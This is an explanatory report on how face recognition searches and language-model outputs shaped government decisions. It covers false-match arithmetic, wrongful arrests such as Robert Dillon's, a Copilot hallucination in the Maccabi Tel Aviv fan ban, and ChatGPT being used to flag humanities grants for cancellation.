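# What wrongful face recognition arrests teach about overseeing AI advice in government

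## What a face search returns, and how officials use AI advice

Face recognition is software that measures how alike two pictures of faces are. Phones use it to unlock for their owners, airlines use it to check passengers at the gate, and police use it to put a name to a stranger in a photograph, often a still from a security camera. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) reports that at least 3,750 state and local law enforcement agencies and 20 federal ones use it in the United States. Sometimes the software points to the wrong person, and police arrest them. The American Civil Liberties Union, a legal advocacy group, counts fifteen publicly known cases in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026), part of a lawsuit on behalf of Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber whom police accused of trying to lure a child in a town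 more than 300 miles from his home.

In all of these cases, an officer received a suggestion from the software, decided how much to believe it, and then acted. Officials in many parts of government now work this way, and the wrongful arrests are a good way to study it because a face search is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

### From a photograph to a list of faces

A phone that unlocks by face makes a one-to-one comparison to check whether the face in front of the camera is the owner's. Police trying to identify a stranger from a picture need a one-to-many search, which compares the picture with a database of known people.

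A face search begins with the probe image, the picture of the unknown person. In a 2019 affidavit published by the NACDL, the US association of criminal defense lawyers, a technical expert lists six points where a person's decision can change the result: which photo to use, which database to search, how to edit the photo, which algorithm to run, how to read the output, and how to confirm it. Cuellar and colleagues mention an officer who copied facial features from sharp pictures and pasted them onto a poor picture of a suspect before searching. The affidavit's expert points out that if such features come from someone else's face, the algorithm cannot distinguish them from the suspect's own.

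The software then finds the face in the probe image, perhaps resizes or enhances it, and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that a neural network computes. Two pictures of the same person should produce similar templates. The gallery, the database of known faces, holds a template for every picture. The software compares the probe's template with those in the gallery and gives each comparison a similarity score.

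The score means little by itself, since each developer picks its own scale. In his talk *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests these products, compares the scores two algorithms gave to the same pair of photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored the pair at 0.41, a strong match on its scale. A 2014 algorithm from NEC scored the pair at 0.56, a non-match on NEC's scale. NIST also warns in its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that the score is not a probability, even when it looks like a percentage. A "93% match" does not mean there is a 93 percent chance that the two pictures show the same person.

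The results of a face search depend on how the operator sets it up. In Grother's illustration, eight gallery faces have scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. If the operator asks for a list of fixed length, the search returns all eight. If the operator sets a threshold of 3.0, it returns only the first, because the second scores 2.998. NIST calls the threshold mode "lights out" when the system acts on the result without review, as at a boarding gate. It calls the fixed list "investigation", because a person is supposed to look through the candidates. Many police searches combine the two. In Grother's account of Clearview AI, a company that sells face search to police, a first search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing. The operator may then lower the threshold to 42 and get two leads from the same evidence, at 43.1 and 42.8.

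If the culprit is not in the gallery, a search that returns a fixed number of faces still returns a full list, and every face on it is a false match. Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in this situation at 100 percent. Low scores may hint at the problem, but a big gallery is likely to contain someone who looks like the culprit, and the search is designed to find that lookalike.

Even if the culprit is in the gallery, every other candidate on the list is wrong, and the culprit may not be ranked first. The New York police system produced lists of 200 or more faces when the affidavit's expert described it. At another department, the person police eventually charged was ranked 319th, so the algorithm had rated 318 other faces as more similar to the suspect's. An analyst reviews the list alongside whatever else is known about the case and picks one candidate or none. Picking none is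 a good result, though unwelcome to a detective with no other leads.

### The arithmetic of false matches

A threshold shortens the list, but how much good this does depends on the size of the gallery. Let f be the false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that nevertheless score at or above the threshold. With N images in the gallery, none of them of the person in the probe image, the expected number of false matches is

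N × f.

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs Florida's FACES system. As of 2022, it held over 38.5 million images, including mugshots and driver's license photos, and at least 196 agencies could search it. With a false match rate of one in a million, roughly what Apple claims for unlocking a phone by face, a single search would put about 38 wrong faces above the threshold (38,500,000 × 0.000001).

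NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance of getting at least one false match as 1 − (1 − f)^N. At this f, a false match is almost certain in a search of FACES but very unlikely in a search of a small gallery. In Grother's example, a casino has a list of 500 known cheats and the same f, so a search of an innocent visitor returns a false match one time in 2,000. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the casino will still have about five false alarms. To hold false matches to one search in a thousand, a gallery the size of FACES would need an f of about one in 38 billion.

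The multiplication relies on several assumptions. The one-in-a-million figure is illustrative, not a measurement of FACES. The calculation treats every image as a different stranger, though one lookalike with three mugshots might take up three places. It also assumes that the software makes N separate comparisons. Most algorithms do, according to NIST, but a significant minority adjust their scores to keep false alarms roughly constant as the gallery grows, so the formula does not hold for them.

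The least accurate assumption is that the false match rate, f, is the same for everybody. For one 2023 algorithm at a fixed threshold, Grother reports a false match rate of about one in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. The number of false matches therefore depends on who is in the gallery as well as on its size. In one of Grother's examples, a gallery holds 20,000 people from a group with an f of one in 100,000 and 80,000 from a group with an f of one in 10 million, and people match falsely only within their own group. If police run photos of 1,000 innocent people from each group against this gallery, the smaller group gets about 200 false matches and the larger group gets 8.

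### How accurate the software is now

NIST tests algorithms that developers submit and publishes the ranking. In August 2026, the French-owned vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported that it ranked first in most of the one-to-many scenarios, including searches of 12 million mugshot identities. It also reported over 40 percent fewer errors than its 2025 entry when matching visa photos with border photos. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports that NEC's early 2025 entry had an error rate of 0.07 percent on 12 million mugshots.

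These errors are misses, searches that fail to return a person who is in the gallery. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N* gives a strict threshold, at which three in a thousand searches for people who are not in the gallery return somebody. If the multiplication above holds, this implies an f of about one in four billion, and even a gallery as large as FACES would then produce a false match in only about one search in a hundred. The figure of 38 therefore does not show what the best software can do. A modern algorithm makes very few mistakes when it has a strict threshold and a good photograph. An agency that asks for a fixed-length list does not apply the threshold, so it loses this protection.

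Face search also depends on good photographs. The low error rates in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) came mostly from excellent mugshots, taken of cooperative subjects with an attendant present. NIST had earlier found (September 2019) that for at least 5 percent of images, the right person often came first on the list but with a score too weak to separate true matches from false ones. Algorithms have improved a great deal since. In 2026, Grother added his own 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with a high score, from a photo taken in shadow and from one with his head turned 90 degrees, but other photos of him still failed. He uses "capture envelope" for the range of pose, lighting, sharpness and resolution within which the software works as advertised, and security footage often falls outside it.

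The evidence is mixed on what happens outside the envelope. Cuellar and colleagues tested this with synthetic faces, which let them gradually degrade images of the same face. They drew a gallery of 167 from some 50,000 computer-generated faces and searched it with 167 probe images, about half of them of people who were not in the gallery, then repeated the process to run it 256 times in all. They varied contrast, brightness, motion blur, head position and resolution, one at a time. The search used ArcFace, an open-source algorithm, with the threshold its developers recommend.

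Misses rose as the pictures got worse, most of all with blur and low resolution. False matches fell, probably because a degraded picture does not closely resemble anyone, so fewer wrong faces score above the match threshold. They were most frequent near the original, good quality, although low contrast and high brightness could also produce many. The highest false match rates were about a twentieth of the highest miss rates. Black women had the most false matches under many conditions, and white men often had the fewest. The gap in false matches narrowed as the pictures got worse, while the gap in misses widened.

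Grother, by contrast, shows that low resolution and a turned head raise the rate of false matches at a given threshold. A face of 32 by 24 pixels can score high against a stranger. Cuellar and colleagues tested one algorithm on 167 artificial faces, while Grother warns about what neural networks may do with input unlike anything in their training, so the findings may differ simply because the software does. Either way, it would be rash to assume that a blurry probe image protects against false matches. Any protection Cuellar's experiment found in blur depended on the threshold. A search set to return a fixed-length list always fills it, and blur only makes the right face less likely to be on it.

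NIST has the larger data on demographic groups. Its one-to-many test uses border photographs of about 350,000 women and men born in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. The results NIST highlights include a false alarm rate about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women, and one about 19 times higher for West African women. Elsewhere in the same table, no group has more than three times the rate of East European women. Group size explains part of the gap, because a group with more faces in the gallery has more chances of a false match. But the gallery holds only a little over three times as many East Asian as East European women, and West African women are the smallest group in it, so most of the gap must come from the algorithms.

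NIST cautions that these ratios do not carry over to galleries with a different mix of people, but they do show that the choice of product matters. In a December 2019 press release, NIST (2019) noted that some algorithms did not have the gap in one-to-many searches, and that the most equitable were also among the most accurate. Poor photographs also cause misses, and changing the algorithm does not fix them. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, these misses can come from underexposure of dark-skinned people or from a lens at the wrong height for very tall or short people.

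### From a candidate to a decision

Police departments generally tell their officers that a search result is an investigative lead, which may direct an inquiry but does not itself justify an arrest. The Jacksonville Beach police, who arrested Dillon, had a written order calling results "strictly investigative leads". Police need probable cause to make an arrest. This is the level of justified suspicion required under US law before police may arrest or search somebody, and it is much less than proof of guilt. To get a warrant, an officer swears a warrant affidavit, a written statement of the facts. A judge decides based on the affidavit, normally without hearing from the suspect, and so cannot weigh facts that the officer leaves out.

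The Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) that prosecutors must give the defense evidence that favors the accused and could matter to guilt or punishment. The affidavit's expert argues that this includes the details of a face search, since a list that ranks other people above the defendant is evidence that someone else looked more like the culprit.

An investigative face search is an example of an AI advisor, a system whose output an official considers before making a decision that the official is formally responsible for. The software cannot make an arrest, but its output can in practice determine whether someone is arrested if the official gives way to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own judgement. A language model that drafts an assessment for a caseworker is also an AI advisor.

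Four controls might keep a wrong suggestion from becoming a wrong decision, or correct the decision afterwards. Independent evidence is evidence of guilt or innocence that the AI output neither produced nor shaped, and it is meant to expose a wrong answer before anybody acts on it. Agencies can also keep a decision record, from which an outsider could reconstruct what the AI was asked, what it answered and what the official did with the answer. Without one, nobody can find out later where the mistake arose. Disclosure means telling a judge, an affected person or the public that AI played a part and how, so that people with a reason to doubt the output know it exists. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge the decision and have it corrected, which is meant for errors the other controls miss.

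## How wrong matches led to arrests

Robert Dillon's arrest is the easiest to follow because his lawyers have reconstructed it almost day by day. Their account, in the amended complaint the ACLU filed in July 2026, makes allegations that Dillon still has to prove. Some quote documents, such as the investigator's notes and the warrant. Others rest on "information and belief", the legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet show.

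The defendants are the city of Jacksonville Beach; its lead investigator, Scott O'Connell; and Sheriff T.K. Waters and Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which ran the search. The ACLU of Florida's case page, *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), lists the suit as "Filed" and includes no answer from the defendants. Outside court, the agencies have blamed O'Connell's investigation or the prosecutors who approved the warrant request.

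### From a McDonald's to an arrest warrant

Shortly before midnight on November 2, 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach asked a girl under twelve, more than once, whether she wanted to leave with him. He left after she called her mother. The next morning an officer watched the restaurant's security footage and took two pictures with his cell phone. The ACLU believes he photographed the computer screen showing the footage, and that these pictures later became the probe images for the face recognition search. Photographing a screen adds glare and loses resolution, and the man's face was already turned to one side and partly in shadow.

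The ACLU puts a lot of weight on the quality of these pictures. It cites guidance from the US standards body for forensic science that face recognition typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes, and may need more in poor conditions. But the ACLU gives no measurement for these probe images. Poor quality also does not by itself explain a false match, since the evidence is mixed on whether bad pictures make false matches more common. Even a clean copy of the footage might have led to Dillon, if he looks enough like the man in it.

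O'Connell took over the case on November 9. The restaurant's manager told him that the man was a regular customer and that she had seen him several times. She had been busy that night and had not seen or heard everything between him and the girl. This gave O'Connell two ordinary leads. Footage of the man's earlier visits might have included a better picture. The man had also collected an order without placing it at the counter, so he may have used the restaurant's app, which would have linked him to a phone number, an email address or a payment card. The ACLU believes that O'Connell followed up neither lead. He searched booking photos and the county's sex offender registry but did not find the man, and in late November he sent a bulletin with the pictures to nearby agencies.

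Walters received the bulletin and ran the pictures through a face search. On December 15 he emailed O'Connell, who wrote in his notes that the photos had "revealed a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon". The ACLU believes the email did not warn O'Connell that the result was only a lead or that the pictures were poor, and did not mention how many other candidates the search had returned or what they scored. If so, Walters gave O'Connell a single name with a misleading percentage instead of the list of candidates.

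O'Connell phoned Dillon that afternoon. As Dillon remembers it, O'Connell said he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the footage, and was convinced they matched. Dillon answered that he lived in Fort Myers and had never been to Jacksonville Beach, only passed its highway exit. He said skin cancer had left him with a scar from his hairline to his nose, and he agreed to let the Fort Myers police come to his home. He then called the Fort Myers police, where an employee told him it sounded like a hoax, and the Jacksonville Beach police, where the person who answered thought it was a scam. Dillon heard nothing more for eight months. According to the ACLU, O'Connell never put his call to Dillon in the case file.

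In January 2024 O'Connell asked colleagues for a photo lineup of six pictures, including Dillon's. Another officer showed them to the manager on January 10, first one at a time and then all together. She wrote that she was "100% percent sure" that number two, Dillon, was the man. More than two months had passed since the incident, and nobody showed the pictures to the girl. The manager's certainty deserves some weight, because she said she knew the man from several visits. But a regular at that McDonald's was very unlikely to be Dillon, who lives more than 300 miles away, and O'Connell did not resolve this contradiction.

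O'Connell also asked for records from license plate readers, cameras that log the plates of passing cars. On January 12 an analyst reported that no reader in the county had recorded either of Dillon's two vehicles on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. This does not clear him, since the readers may have missed his car or he could have come in another one. But this was the only check O'Connell ordered after the search whose result the face match could not have influenced, and it did not support the match.

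The case file has no entries between January 19 and July 31, 2024, when O'Connell sent a warrant request to the State Attorney's Office, the local prosecutor. A judge signed the warrant the next day. O'Connell's affidavit repeated the "93% match". It said that the manager had given "a similar suspect description as the victim", although the ACLU questions whether police ever took a description from the girl. It also said that the man she picked was "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". The match and her choice would have looked to the judge like two separate pieces of evidence against Dillon, although the second existed only because of the first.

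The affidavit left out almost all the evidence that pointed away from Dillon. O'Connell did not mention that the suspect was a regular customer, that Dillon lived hundreds of miles away, or that Dillon had denied involvement. He also omitted the scar, the plate search, and his department's rule that search results are only leads. He described the lineup as sequential, meaning one picture at a time, although the manager had also seen all six at once.

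On August 26, 2024, a deputy arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife. When Dillon protested, the deputy replied that the investigation was "all Jacksonville". Dillon spent the night in jail and got out by borrowing money and pledging the title to his truck. Prosecutors dropped the charges on October 24.

### The other known cases

In April 2026, Yu and Wessler of the ACLU's Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project published a list of fourteen wrongful arrests, including Dillon's. Most of the facts in the table below come from their list and from the amended complaint, which summarizes many of the same cases to argue that police had fair warning.

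Three of the cases also rely on other accounts. The local television report *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (Action News Jax, 2026) covers the arrest of Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man whom the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office suspected of stealing a car. Some details about Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, come from CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). This is a blog post by a company that sells face comparison software, so it is not a strong source. The facts about Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, suspected of check fraud, come from ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). A dash marks a detail that these accounts do not give.

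| Person arrested | Search result | What police took as confirmation | Evidence against the match | Time in jail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, February 2019 | False match | An officer's comparison of the faces | An alibi miles from the scene; DNA and fingerprint results still to come | 10 days |
| Michael Oliver, Detroit, July 2019 | False match | Photo lineup | Full tattoo sleeves | 3 days |
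| Robert Williams, Detroit, January 2020 | False match | Photo lineup | – | About 30 hours |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, February 2023 | False match | Photo lineup | Eight months pregnant | – |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Kentucky, 2024 | False match to a check fraud suspect | Nothing, according to his lawsuit | He was not at the bank when the check came in | – |
| Trevis Williams, New York, April 2025 | False match | A visual identification | Eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect | – |
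| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, for police in Fargo, North Dakota, July 2025 | False match to a bank thief | A visual identification | Records that later cleared her | Four months, according to CaraComp |
| Jalil Richardson, North Carolina, for Jacksonville, March 2026 | One of several candidates, which the sheriff's office called an "85% match" | Photo lineup | At work 400 miles away | Nearly three months (ACLU); more than 50 days (Action News Jax) |

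In nearly all of these cases, police followed the search result with a second check of the face, usually a photo lineup, and then made an arrest. Yu and Wessler count at least seven cases in which a witness picked the innocent person from a lineup, and Richardson's case brings the total to at least eight.

The ACLU has a convincing explanation for why witnesses confirm wrong matches. A face search finds people who look like the culprit. Police then fill the rest of the lineup with people who look like the person the search found. That person is therefore likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup, so even a witness with a good memory will tend to choose him.

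In other cases an officer made the comparison, as with Parks and with Alonzo Sawyer, whom Maryland transit police arrested in March 2022. Officers in Maryland also relied on their own comparison of photos to seek the arrest of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. An officer making this comparison already knows which match the software suggested, and that can influence the officer's judgment. The task is hard even without that influence. Professional examiners have an average error rate of about 30 percent in simulated face recognition tasks, according to the ACLU.

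The evidence against the match was often something a face search cannot measure. A template describes only a face, so it omits height, weight, pregnancy and tattooed arms, as does a lineup of face photos. Comparing Trevis Williams's height with the suspect's would have added information that neither the software nor a witness looking at six faces had. Such checks were easy and more useful than the ones police made.

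Distance was another warning sign. Five of the fifteen people in the ACLU's count lived far from the crime: Kimberlee Williams, Richardson, Lipps, Dillon, and Randal Reid, whom Georgia police arrested on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he had never visited. A detective who works from witnesses and local records mostly finds local suspects. A gallery that covers a whole state or country can return a lookalike from anywhere in it, including people with no connection to the place where the crime happened. Distance also makes these suspects easier to rule out, if anyone asks where they were that day.

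Not every case fits the pattern. Osorio accuses the detective of relying on the match alone, with no lineup or other confirmation. The match that led police to Jason Killinger in Reno, Nevada, in September 2023 came from a casino's system rather than a police search. In some other cases police concealed the software, but the judge who signed Dillon's warrant knew about the search. However, she had none of the facts that would have made her doubt it.

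Yu and Wessler report that most of the people wrongfully arrested are Black, though they also note white victims such as Kimberlee Williams. Higher false match rates for some groups could explain the racial disparity, as could galleries with a disproportionate number of Black people's mugshots or police running more searches in some neighborhoods than in others. Nobody can separate these causes without records of the searches that did not end in a wrongful arrest.

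### Counting the cases

The ACLU had counted fourteen wrongful arrests by April 2026, and Richardson's brought the count to fifteen in July. Osorio's, which was not on the list, makes sixteen. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes "Nick", a 38-year-old man whom Jacksonville sheriff's officers wrongly identified. He appears to be someone other than Richardson or Dillon, so his case is probably the seventeenth.

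The count of sixteen or seventeen arrests since 2019 is not a rate, so it doesn't show whether these arrests are isolated mistakes or a small part of a larger problem. The number may seem small when thousands of agencies use the technology, and Yu and Wessler recall that its supporters called Robert Williams's arrest an isolated mistake when the ACLU sued over it in 2021.

A worked example in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows why a raw count of incidents cannot be turned into a rate of harm. The count depends on how often a system causes harm per use, how much people use it, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. A rise in the count could come from any of the three.

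A wrongful arrest reaches a database of AI failures only if somebody detects the harm, recognizes it as a failure of AI, records it and reports it. Cases can drop out at every step. If police do not mention the face recognition search and prosecutors later drop the charges, the person arrested may never learn that software was involved. The count also leaves out innocent people who plead guilty.

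Disputed convictions are also hard to classify. In 2015 Jacksonville detectives ran a poor photo of a drug suspect through FACES, the Florida system, which rated the match with Willie Allen Lynch as weak. An analyst still sent officers his photo and criminal history and told them he was the likely culprit. Lynch has always maintained that the match was false, but he is not on the ACLU's list.

Cases can also take years to become public. Reid's took two months after his arrest, but Christopher Gatlin's, in St. Louis, took more than three years, and Kimberlee Williams's took nearly five. The counts for recent years will therefore keep growing. The ACLU's April list had two arrests from 2024, those of Dillon and of Javier Lorenzano-Nunez in Phoenix. Osorio's, which became public later, brings the total to three.

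Where a wrongful arrest happens also affects how likely it is to become known. Three of the known arrests were in Detroit, and either two or three began in or around Jacksonville. Those police forces may be worse than others, but local reporters and lawyers also learn what to look for from a first lawsuit or news story. Action News Jax's *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest* (2026) notes that the station was the first to report Dillon's arrest. The station also covered Richardson's.

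The share of face recognition arrests that are wrongful can't be calculated, because no agency publishes a national count of people arrested after a face recognition lead. Mengesha and colleagues looked for substitutes. Government auditors found about 60,000 searches by seven federal agencies over roughly five years to April 2023, but state and local police run most searches, and nobody keeps a systematic inventory of those. Dividing the sixteen known wrongful arrests by 60,000 would be meaningless, because almost all of them came from state and local investigations.

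They also estimated how many jurisdictions use the technology. A survey had found it in 54 of 268 cities, or 20 percent, in 2020. Extending the earlier trend, they estimated 24 percent in 2022 and 27 percent in 2024, with a range of 20 to 41 percent for 2024. This measures only whether a police department has the software, so a department that runs ten searches a year counts the same as one that runs ten thousand.

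The number of wrongful arrests is also uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues found two in 2022 and two in 2024 on the ACLU's list. Since use of the technology was growing, that would suggest that each use was becoming slightly safer. A second source, a public database of AI incidents, listed six people harmed in 2022 and between 15 and 71 in 2024, a wide range because one entry can cover many people. Those figures would suggest that each use was becoming less safe. The researchers labelled the trend "Unclassifiable", which is right on this evidence. The known cases prove that a false match can put an innocent person in jail, and they set a minimum for how often it has happened. They cannot show whether it happens in one in ten arrests that begin with a face search or one in ten thousand.

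### Bad software or bad police work

None of the agencies that have commented on Dillon's arrest has defended how police used the match. Sheriff Waters has said he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering him a face recognition hit as probable cause. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES and was a defendant until the ACLU amended its complaint, said that search results are never "matches" and that officers must establish probable cause independently. It said the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to rely solely on a photo in a search result.

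An article in a biometrics trade publication takes a similar view. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) argues that the arrests went wrong because police treated candidate matches as probable cause when they were only leads to investigate.

This argument has considerable merit. O'Connell could have doubted, without understanding neural networks, that a crabber from Fort Myers was a regular at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. In Parks's case, the police only had to wait for their own laboratory results. In most of the cases in the table, somebody could have ruled out the suspect with a phone call, a work schedule or a tape measure. Under department policies, officers were already not supposed to rely on the software alone.

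Face searches also find the right person, and do so very reliably when the software is modern and the picture is good. These successes rarely become stories about software, and a list of wrongful arrests excludes them by design. Police also arrested innocent people because of mistaken witnesses long before they had face recognition. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis must subtract any harm an AI system prevents by displacing other causes of harm. For face searches, that would mean comparing them with what detectives would otherwise have done, and the known cases don't include that comparison.

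However, the cases make good police work look like a more reliable remedy than it is. People are on the ACLU's list because something eventually cleared them, so it is unsurprising that nearly all of them had an alibi or an obvious physical difference from the culprit. An innocent man who lives two streets from the crime, has the right build and was at home alone would have no such evidence to show a careful detective. Any such men are probably in prison or have convictions on their records, and nobody has counted them. The list can show that police ignored good evidence of innocence, but not that such evidence always exists.

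The argument also depends on the investigation of a lead being separate from the lead itself. Pinellas criticized the officer for relying "solely" on the search, but he also had a witness who was completely sure. The Jacksonville Beach order required the department to make its "own identity determination and not solely" use the search results, but it did not define what would count. An officer could reasonably believe that a photo lineup met this requirement. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026) has the same weakness. It advises officers to confirm a result with independent evidence and gives "a witness" as one of its two examples. A witness choosing from a lineup that police built around the search result does not provide independent evidence, because the software helped to produce the identification.

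In each case, an analyst also passed the software's results to the investigator, and the uncertainty was lost at that step. The Pinellas office insists that there are no matches, but according to O'Connell's notes, a sergeant in another sheriff's office described Dillon as a "93% match", and the same office allegedly called Richardson an "85% match". In Lynch's case, the detectives conceded that nobody had given them the photos of the other people FACES had returned. Investigators can be blamed for believing what they received, but the agency that ran the search chose what to send them.

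The Jacksonville Beach police said that the decision to go ahead with a warrant belonged solely to the State Attorney's Office, but that office and the judge had only O'Connell's account. The ACLU alleges that no supervisor in either police agency reviewed the search result, the lineup or the affidavit.

The complaint is not entirely consistent about who was at fault. It calls O'Connell's conduct the predictable result of poor training and weak policy, but it also has a section on his past employment and conduct, which argues that the city should not have hired him. Both could be true, but the more the failure was due to one unsuitable officer, the less we can learn from it about other departments.

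Richardson's arrest is the best evidence against that narrower explanation. It came in March 2026, seventeen months after prosecutors dropped the case against Dillon. The crime was different, and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the whole investigation itself. By the ACLU's account, the sheriff's officers again described one candidate as a percentage match, showed a witness a lineup with his face in it, and took no other investigative step before they sought his arrest, conduct Waters had said he would throw an officer out for.

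## Language models in agency decisions

Police need a photograph, a gallery and special software to run a face search, but an official who wants advice from a language model only has to type a question. A language model is software, trained on huge amounts of text, that writes a reply to almost any request, or prompt. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot are familiar examples.

In 2025 language models contributed to a ban on visiting football fans in England, the cancellation of US humanities grants, and a review of contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. MPs and a police inspector investigated the fan ban, and a federal court examined the grant cancellations. The evidence about the contract review is weaker because it comes mainly from journalists and the engineer who wrote the software.

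### The football match that never happened

In November 2025 the English club Aston Villa was due to host the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. On October 16 the city council's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on big events, decided that Maccabi's fans should get no tickets. West Midlands Police had at first planned for the fans to come, but changed its position because of the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

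According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by British MPs, some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam came from a query to Copilot. The committee saw this evidence in confidence and does not quote the query, so the public cannot tell whether the officer asked a leading question. The best-known result is a nonexistent match against West Ham United on November 9, 2023, which the police described to the panel as Maccabi's most recent in the UK.

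The invented match appeared in a written report for a meeting on October 24, eight days after the panel had decided on the ban. It therefore did not cause the ban, although the headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* put the error "behind" the decision. The report still mattered because the panel's chair had promised "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" at that meeting, but it could only help to defend an existing ban.

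Other material from Copilot reached the panel earlier. On October 9 the chair asked the police for a clearer rationale, and the officer in overall command replied by letter the next day. The committee found that the letter contained questionable claims, some of them from an AI search. The letter described people thrown into the river and disorder "targeted towards Muslim communities". Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of police forces, reviewed recordings of the panel's meetings for *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. He found that the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the panel on October 16, but that the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban. He concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, had affected the force's assessment. Copilot probably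 strengthened a case that the police were already inclined to make.

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the October 24 report, and some of them probably had nothing to do with AI. The report said 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told Cooke's team they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 as the number in Paris for a different match. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, called the figure a "professional assumption". The claim about the river reversed what had happened. Dutch police reported that one person, a Maccabi supporter, was thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

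Nobody can now separate all of Copilot's errors from the officers' own. The force did not record its October 1 video call with the Dutch commanders, and the officer who took notes by hand disposed of them after turning them into an email. Cooke also found that some of the October 24 report's contents had never gone through the force's intelligence unit, whose job was to check such material, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report.

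Outsiders discovered the problem by checking the claims. In November the *Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police about the report, and they did not recognize parts of it. On December 1 MPs asked Guildford about the West Ham match. He blamed "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On January 6 he told them that the force did "not use AI" and that the match came from a Google search. Meanwhile someone at the force had told Cooke's inspectors that the match came from Copilot and was "an AI hallucination", the usual term for false information that a model makes up. Guildford corrected his evidence in a letter on January 12.

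The committee accepted that Guildford had not misled it on purpose. Officers had used Copilot without authorization, and at first nobody told him, though others in the force knew by January 6. In August 2026 the IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales, announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. Guildford, the head of a large police force, had been asked directly about AI and had twice given Parliament the wrong answer because the report did not show where its claims came from.

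### Grants sorted by a one-line question

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds books, research, museums and archives. Outside experts, agency staff and an advisory council normally review applications before the agency's head decides. In early April 2025 the government canceled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. McMahon (2026), a federal judge in New York, ruled in May 2026 that the cancellations were unlawful. Her decision in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reconstructed the cancellation process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

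In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). In response, staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated recent grants as high, medium or low for their connection to the subjects in his orders, or as "N/A". In March two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, arrived at the NEH from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting unit. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before.

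Fox took the grants that the staff had marked "N/A" and pasted the short description of each into ChatGPT with the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and to answer in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, with an explanation that only restated the topic and added "#DEI". It also answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibit, the repair of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and a project to digitize old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It gave the same answer for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction, because the event affected Black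 civil rights. Fox testified that he agreed with this last answer because the film was "focused on a singular race".

He combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in a spreadsheet with a "DEI Rationale" column and sent it to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting head. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written any of the rationales, but he noticed that some of them made no sense. On April 1 he emailed Fox that grants should continue if their rationales showed no connection with DEI, but he added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Fox then sent the cancellation notices from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

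The agency told grantees in the notices that their projects no longer served its priorities and failed to comply with the terms of the grant, and that it was redirecting its money toward the president's agenda. The notices did not mention DEI, the rationales or ChatGPT, so a scholar who received one could not have known that there was a one-line chatbot answer to dispute. One grantee had already taken a year's leave from her university because the grant required it, and another lost a fellowship that depended on the money.

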